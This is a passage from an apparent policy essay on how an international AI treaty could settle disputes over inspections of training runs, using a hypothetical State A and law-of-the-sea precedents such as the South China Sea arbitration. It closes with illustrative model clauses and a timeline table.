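On day 2 the developer sues for compensation in a State A court, claiming that inspectors leaked its trade secrets after their earlier visit. If State A has written the body's immunity into its law, the judge should dismiss the claim without deciding whether there was a leak. The developer might argue that it has no reasonable alternative to going to court, but the arbitration clause above would defeat that argument.

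So the developer requests arbitration instead. If the treaty provides an emergency arbitrator, by day 8 she could order the body to preserve its access logs, lock the files from the earlier visit and keep the inspectors who made that visit away from the developer's other sites. The developer will want her to suspend all inspections until the case ends. She should refuse, because a different team can inspect the disputed site, and a suspension would let State A's training run finish.

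A developer would find it difficult to prove that the body leaked its information. An employee of the developer or an outside hacker might have taken the same files, and the body would hold many of the records that could show who did. The treaty could shift the burden of proof to the body once the developer shows that its information left the body's custody and reached an outsider. The body would then have to show that it had followed its security rules. Inspectors could also put a different hidden mark in each copy they take, which might identify the source of a leak.

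The arbitrators would then have to value the secrets, and the cost of developing them could differ greatly from the profit a competitor gained from them. If the case took as long as the Bank for International Settlements case did from the share buyout to the final award, the developer would get its decision around day 986. That is slow but tolerable for a claim about money, provided the logs are preserved.

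State A could also adopt the claim as its own, a practice called diplomatic protection, and bring it under its arbitration clause with the body. This would help a developer that lacked an arbitration clause. But State A would then control the case, and it might offer to drop the claim if the body stopped asking to see inside the data centre.

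## Combining the routes in one treaty

A treaty that offers several routes gives State A new ways to delay. It could argue that a case belongs before a different tribunal, exclude military disputes from every tribunal, or withdraw from the treaty during arbitration. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea solves part of this problem by letting states choose a court and sending them to arbitration when their choices differ. An AI treaty could copy that default, but it should leave out the Convention's opt-out for military activities because State A would use it immediately.

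### A menu with a default

Governments negotiating the Convention in the 1970s could not agree on one court, so they let each state choose. Under Article 287, in the United Nations' *Settlement of Disputes*, a state may choose the Convention's own tribunal (ITLOS), the ICJ, ordinary arbitration, or special arbitration for subjects such as fisheries. ITLOS's *Declarations made by States Parties under article 287* records that Belgium chose ITLOS and the ICJ because it prefers courts that already exist. A dispute goes to the procedure both states have chosen, or to arbitration if their choices differ or either state has made none.

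The default procedure matters more than the list of options, since most members have never chosen one. A state can't avoid a case by staying silent. It also can't end one by claiming that the tribunal has no jurisdiction, because Article 288 lets the tribunal decide that. The International Law Commission's *Settlement of disputes clauses* (2010) notes that in 1953 the Commission wanted the ICJ to settle jurisdictional disputes in arbitrations. That would not work for an AI body, because it can't appear before the ICJ.

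As in Argentina's case over the oil project near the Falkland Islands, ITLOS can issue interim orders before the arbitrators are appointed. But under Article 290, the two sides first have two weeks to agree on a different court. This delay would take up almost a sixth of State A's training run, which is another reason to have a judge on call.

A state's choice of court under Article 287 doesn't affect its duty to accept the jurisdiction of the Seabed Disputes Chamber, where the Seabed Authority can appear as a party. An AI treaty should copy this limit. It could let states choose a court for disputes with each other but set one route for disputes with the body.

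### Which procedure comes first

Many treaties require states to try procedures in a set order. *The Dispute Settlement Mechanisms in Major Multilateral Treaties* (Kedgley Laidlaw and Kang, 2018) gives the example of the 1990 convention on migrant workers, whose members must negotiate, then arbitrate, and may go to the ICJ only if they have failed to organize the arbitration within six months. If State B requested arbitration on day 6 and State A ignored the request, State B could go to the ICJ on about day 189. An AI treaty should instead let a claimant start with whichever procedure can give it a binding decision.

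Unless the treaty sets an order for the routes, two tribunals might hear the same claim. Members of the International Law Commission worried about this in 1954, when they drafted two treaties on statelessness that would have created a special tribunal alongside the ICJ. Their drafts assigned disputes between states to the special tribunal and left the ICJ only those that nobody had referred to that tribunal. An AI treaty could simply bar a claimant from bringing the same claim twice. The bar should apply only to that claimant, because otherwise an ally of State A could file a weak case against it first and shut out both State B and the body.

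A promise in another treaty can also block a case. Australia and New Zealand sued Japan under the Law of the Sea Convention over its fishing for southern bluefin tuna, and in August 1999 ITLOS ordered limits on the catch. A year later, arbitrators dismissed the case and lifted the order because they thought a 1993 tuna treaty between the three countries displaced the Convention's procedures. Under that treaty, a dispute went to court only if all three agreed. State A may well have a technology agreement with State B that provides for "consultations", and arbitrators could treat it the same way. The AI treaty should state that no other agreement displaces its procedures unless that agreement mentions them by name.

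### The South China Sea arbitration

The Philippines started an arbitration against China in January 2013 over China's claims to most of the South China Sea. Arbitration applied by default because neither country had chosen a court. China refused to take part. The Convention's arbitration rules allow a case to continue without one side, but the arbitrators must satisfy themselves that they have jurisdiction and that the claim is well founded in fact and law.

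The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The South China Sea Arbitration* (2016), a press release on the award, describes how the tribunal proceeded without China's participation. The tribunal treated a position paper that China published in December 2014 as a formal objection and held a separate hearing on it. It also questioned the Philippines, appointed experts on coral reefs and navigation, and obtained old surveys from British and French archives. The tribunal therefore considered China's main legal arguments, but China did not have to answer any questions about them.

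On 12 July 2016 the arbitrators ruled unanimously that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources inside its "nine-dash line". They also held that it had violated the Philippines' rights by, among other things, building an artificial island in Philippine waters. China did much of its island-building while the case was pending, and the Philippines had not asked for an interim order. The arbitrators found that this construction had destroyed evidence of the reefs' natural condition and breached China's duties as a party to the case, but by then the reefs had been built over.

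China rejected the award and kept the islands. After a new Philippine president chose not to press the award in order to improve relations, China let Filipino fishermen return to Scarborough Shoal in October 2016. It later blocked them again. Other governments still cite the award, which has given the Philippines diplomatic support but not control of the disputed waters.

If State A refused to take part, an AI tribunal would have a harder time than the South China Sea arbitrators did in 2016. They could study old charts of the reefs, whereas nobody outside State A would have records of its training run. The treaty should therefore let a tribunal draw conclusions against a state that withholds evidence only it has. The South China Sea case was also slow, taking five months to form the tribunal and about three more years to reach the award.

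### Excluding military disputes

Article 298 of the Convention lets states exclude three kinds of dispute from its compulsory procedures: certain disputes about sea boundaries, disputes about military activities and some law enforcement, and disputes that the UN Security Council is handling. China excluded all three in August 2006.

This affected the Philippines' case. Philippine marines had been in a stand-off with Chinese naval and law enforcement vessels at Second Thomas Shoal, and the arbitrators held that they could not rule on it because it was military. But they did rule on the artificial islands, because they declined to call these military when China itself had repeatedly said they were not.

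Russia tried to change its description of an incident after Ukraine went to court. In November 2018, Russia seized three Ukrainian naval vessels near the Kerch Strait and charged the sailors with crossing its border illegally. When Ukraine asked ITLOS to order the release of the vessels and crews, Russia said the dispute was military and skipped the hearing. The judges considered what had happened rather than how it was labelled, and in May 2019 they ordered Russia to release them. Arbitrators took over the case and found in 2022 that part of the incident had been military.

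If an AI treaty had the same opt-out, these rulings would help the body only when State A had already treated the data centre as commercial, for example by letting the developer advertise it to customers. If State A had called the site military from the start, the tribunal would have to settle that claim before it could hear the case, as the ICJ might under an exclusion like Germany's. A state may also exclude military disputes at any time. A new exclusion doesn't affect a pending case, but State A could turn the inspectors away on day 1 and file its exclusion before the body brought a case.

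The Convention does put states that opt out at a disadvantage, because a state that excludes a subject can't sue others over it without their consent. Argentina faced this restriction after Ghana detained one of its navy's ships, the *Libertad*, in October 2012 over unpaid Argentine debts. Argentina had excluded military disputes, so it withdrew part of its exclusion on 26 October, as recorded in ITLOS's *Declarations made by States Parties under article 298*. It began a case within days, and ITLOS ordered the ship's release that December. But two rivals with military data centres might welcome the restriction, since each would be protected from being sued by the other.

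The treaty could keep a military exemption from inspection if State A couldn't also avoid the judges who decide whether the exemption applies. Scher and colleagues propose a better way to protect military secrets. Their draft covers military and intelligence data centres but allows lighter checks there, with more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. They admit that some members might think the difference unfair. Article 302 of the Law of the Sea Convention (United Nations, 1982) offers a useful rule for evidence. A state may withhold information whose disclosure would harm its essential security interests, but other states can still use the dispute procedures against it.

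The opt-out for disputes before the Security Council would be especially harmful. If the body reported State A to the Council, State A could ask the arbitrators to drop the body's case.

### The EU's rule on outside tribunals

Article 344 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bars EU members from taking disputes with each other about EU law to an outside court, and it covers more disputes than it seems to.

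Ireland learned this when it tried to stop Britain, then an EU member, from running a plant at Sellafield that made mixed-oxide (MOX) nuclear fuel. Ireland feared pollution of the Irish Sea and began an arbitration under the Law of the Sea Convention in October 2001. The arbitrators suspended the case in June 2003 because EU law might govern it, and the European Commission then sued Ireland. In May 2006 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Ireland had broken what is now Article 344. The EU had also joined the Convention, so the parts Ireland relied on had become EU law. The arbitration ended in 2008 without a ruling on pollution.

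The Court went further in Opinion 2/13, in December 2014, when it rejected the draft agreement for the EU to join the European Convention on Human Rights. One of its reasons was that EU members could still have sued each other at the human rights court over matters of EU law. The Court held that the agreement had to rule out such cases expressly, even though Article 344 already forbade them.

An AI treaty would probably meet the same objection. The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, so if the EU joined the treaty, much of it would become EU law. A lawsuit between France and Germany over a training run would then belong in Luxembourg. A lawsuit between France and Japan would not, but the judges in Luxembourg also object to outside tribunals that give binding interpretations of EU law or decide which powers belong to the EU and which to its members. In 2019 they accepted the investment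 tribunal in the EU's trade agreement with Canada, partly because it could treat EU law only as a fact. Wording along these lines should satisfy them:

> 1. The procedures in this Agreement do not apply to disputes between members of the European Union, or between a member and the Union, so far as those disputes concern EU law.
> 2. A tribunal may consider a Party's domestic law, including EU law, only as a fact. Its view of that law does not bind the Party's courts.
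> 3. If a claim concerns both the European Union and one of its members, they shall state within two days which of them will answer it. If they do not, both shall answer it.

The third paragraph adapts a rule from the Law of the Sea Convention that makes the EU and its members jointly liable if they don't say who is responsible for a matter. Without a deadline, State A could spend weeks discussing with the EU which of them should reply.

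If State A and State B were both EU members, the wording might prevent State B from using the AI treaty's fast procedure. But the body could still use that procedure, and the EU's court can act within days, as it did over the Białowieża forest.

### Banning reservations or losing members

Article 309 of the Law of the Sea Convention bans reservations except where other articles permit them, as Article 298 does for military disputes. Four of the five permanent members of the Security Council have joined the convention, and all four have excluded military disputes. The United States has not joined.

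Banning all reservations would make an AI treaty's dispute articles the same for every state. But it might also keep out the United States and China, which have rejected ICJ clauses in several human rights treaties and are home to many of the most capable developers. Letting each state exclude whatever it likes could leave the body with a right to inspect that it could never enforce.

A ban on reservations does not always prevent exceptions either. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows no reservations to its articles, but a 1998 American law lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. The treaty gives the president no such power, and nobody has yet tested the conflict.

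Still, both countries have accepted compulsory procedures when membership was valuable enough. Both joined the WTO even though they could not opt out of its dispute system. Scher and colleagues propose a comparable benefit, since members could buy AI chips from each other while non-members generally could not. That would attract most countries, but it would have less effect on the United States and China, which have their own chip industries.

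The best compromise is probably to make the ICJ optional and everything else compulsory. Governments that distrust the Court would keep some control because they help choose the arbitrators. This rule would be weaker than the compulsory ICJ clause suggested earlier for State B's lawsuit, but the Court is too slow for that dispute. The founders should insist on urgent access orders, since a state that excluded them could enjoy the benefits of membership while keeping inspectors waiting for months. If the United States or China refused to join over this, an exclusion of two or three years would be a smaller loss than a permanent one. A state using the exclusion should, like Argentina, lose the right to request such orders against others.

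### Leaving during a case

A state that expects to lose a dispute may try to leave the treaty, but leaving usually doesn't stop a case that has already been filed. Liechtenstein sued Guatemala at the ICJ in December 1951 over Guatemala's treatment of the businessman Friedrich Nottebohm. Guatemala's acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction expired the following month, but the Court decided in 1953 that the case could continue.

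An opponent can also file during the notice period. In November 2012, eight days after the ICJ ruled on the sea boundary between Colombia and Nicaragua, Colombia announced that it was leaving the regional treaty that gave the Court jurisdiction. Nicaragua filed another case the day before the withdrawal took effect, a year later, and in 2016 the Court held that it had jurisdiction.

The danger is greatest for breaches discovered after a state has left. Suppose State A gives notice on day 1, and inspectors find proof of the training run only after State A has left. Under Article 317 of the Law of the Sea Convention, a state may leave on a year's notice but keeps the obligations it has already incurred. The article doesn't specify whether anyone can still file a new case about them. The 2025 draft superintelligence agreement would require a departing state to give up or disable its large clusters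 of AI chips during its twelve-month notice period, but it has no rule on pending disputes.

Finke suggests a notice period of four months for withdrawal, which is shorter than most in a sample of 86 agreements. He chose it because a member might need to respond if a rival outside the treaty started building a large data centre. Four months is long enough for the urgent procedures but too short to deal with a late discovery. A longer period combined with a right to bring claims after the state has left would be safer.

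North Korea found another loophole. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires a state to give three months' notice before leaving and to explain which extraordinary events made it leave. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it a day before it took effect. In January 2003 it claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. According to Finke, the UN does not recognize the withdrawal as legitimate, but that didn't stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. An AI treaty should require a state that suspends its notice to restart the full notice period if it later decides to leave.

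Survival clauses preserve a court's jurisdiction over a state that has left a treaty, but they don't make that state obey. Russia stopped being a party to the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022, and the European Court of Human Rights still decides cases about what Russia did before then. But Russia's parliament had already passed a law against carrying out the court's later judgments.

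### A model set of clauses

The following clauses are illustrative, and no government has proposed them. They assume that a small permanent chamber issues only urgent orders and that arbitrators from an approved list make final decisions. The EU wording above would accompany them.

> 1. The Organization, a Party, a developer or a staff member with a claim under this article may ask the President of the Chamber for an urgent order. The President shall decide within three days. At the request of the Organization or a Party, the order may require access to a site or a pause in training of up to thirty days. The order binds until the tribunal hearing the claim changes it.
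> 2. Either the Organization or a Party may take a dispute between them to arbitration. The tribunal shall be in place within ten days of the request and decide within sixty. The President shall fill any seat still empty after seven days. A Party may challenge a finding of breach within ten days, and the finding stands unless the tribunal suspends it.
> 3. A dispute between two Parties goes to the International Court of Justice if both have chosen it in writing. Otherwise it goes to arbitration under paragraph 2.
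> 4. A developer may take a claim against the Organization to arbitration, and the tribunal shall decide within a year. Staff may go to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization.
> 5. No claimant may bring the same claim twice. A request for an advisory opinion, a finding of breach or a referral to the United Nations does not suspend a case. A case does not delay penalties for refusing entry unless a tribunal orders a delay.
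> 6. No Party may make a reservation to this article or exclude military disputes from it. A Party may withhold secrets that are not needed to decide the case.
> 7. Withdrawal takes effect twelve months after notice, and a suspended notice lapses. Pending cases continue. For two years after a Party leaves, claimants may bring claims about its conduct as a member.

The dispute between the body and State A goes to arbitration because each can appear there in its own name. The sixty-day limit gives the arbitrators little time, but most of the dispute concerns one treaty exemption and one building. State A uses the same procedure to challenge a finding of breach, so it can't delay the body's case by demanding a different court.

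State B can use the ICJ only if State A has chosen it too. Otherwise the dispute goes to arbitration, which would be faster. Many states would still prefer the ICJ for some disputes, such as one about compensation for a cyberattack, where the authority of the judgment might matter more than speed.

Developers get arbitration because their claims are mostly about money, and a year gives both sides time to trace a leak and estimate the losses. Staff get an existing tribunal because it has decades of case law and using it costs a new organization less than creating its own. The treaty can't set that tribunal's deadlines, so an evaluator who loses her job would depend on the urgent order to suspend her dismissal.

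Paragraph 5 allows requests for advisory opinions without letting them delay anything else. If the council asks the ICJ what the military exemption means, the arbitrators should decide State A's case without waiting for the Court's answer, then apply that answer to later cases.

The table applies the clauses and the default penalties suggested earlier to the worked dispute. All its dates are hypothetical and based on those clauses. It assumes that an internal panel finds State A in breach on day 18.

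| Step in the worked dispute | Route | Request or notice | Urgent order | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body seeks access to State A's site | Arbitration | Day 2 | Day 5 | Day 62 |
| Penalties for refusing entry | Automatic | Day 2 | None needed | Begin on day 10 |
| State B seeks a halt to the run | Arbitration, unless both states chose the ICJ | Day 6 | Day 9 | Day 66 |
| State A challenges the finding of breach | Arbitration | Day 28 | Day 31, if it asks for a suspension | Day 88 |
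| Developer claims for leaked secrets | Arbitration | Day 2 | Day 5 | Day 367 |
| **Training run ends if nobody stops it** | | | | **Day 90** |

The pause ordered on day 5 would expire on day 35. The arbitrators, in place since day 12, would have to extend it to keep the run from resuming before their award. If they did, and then ruled on day 62 that the site was military, State A could restart the run where it had stopped and finish around day 147.
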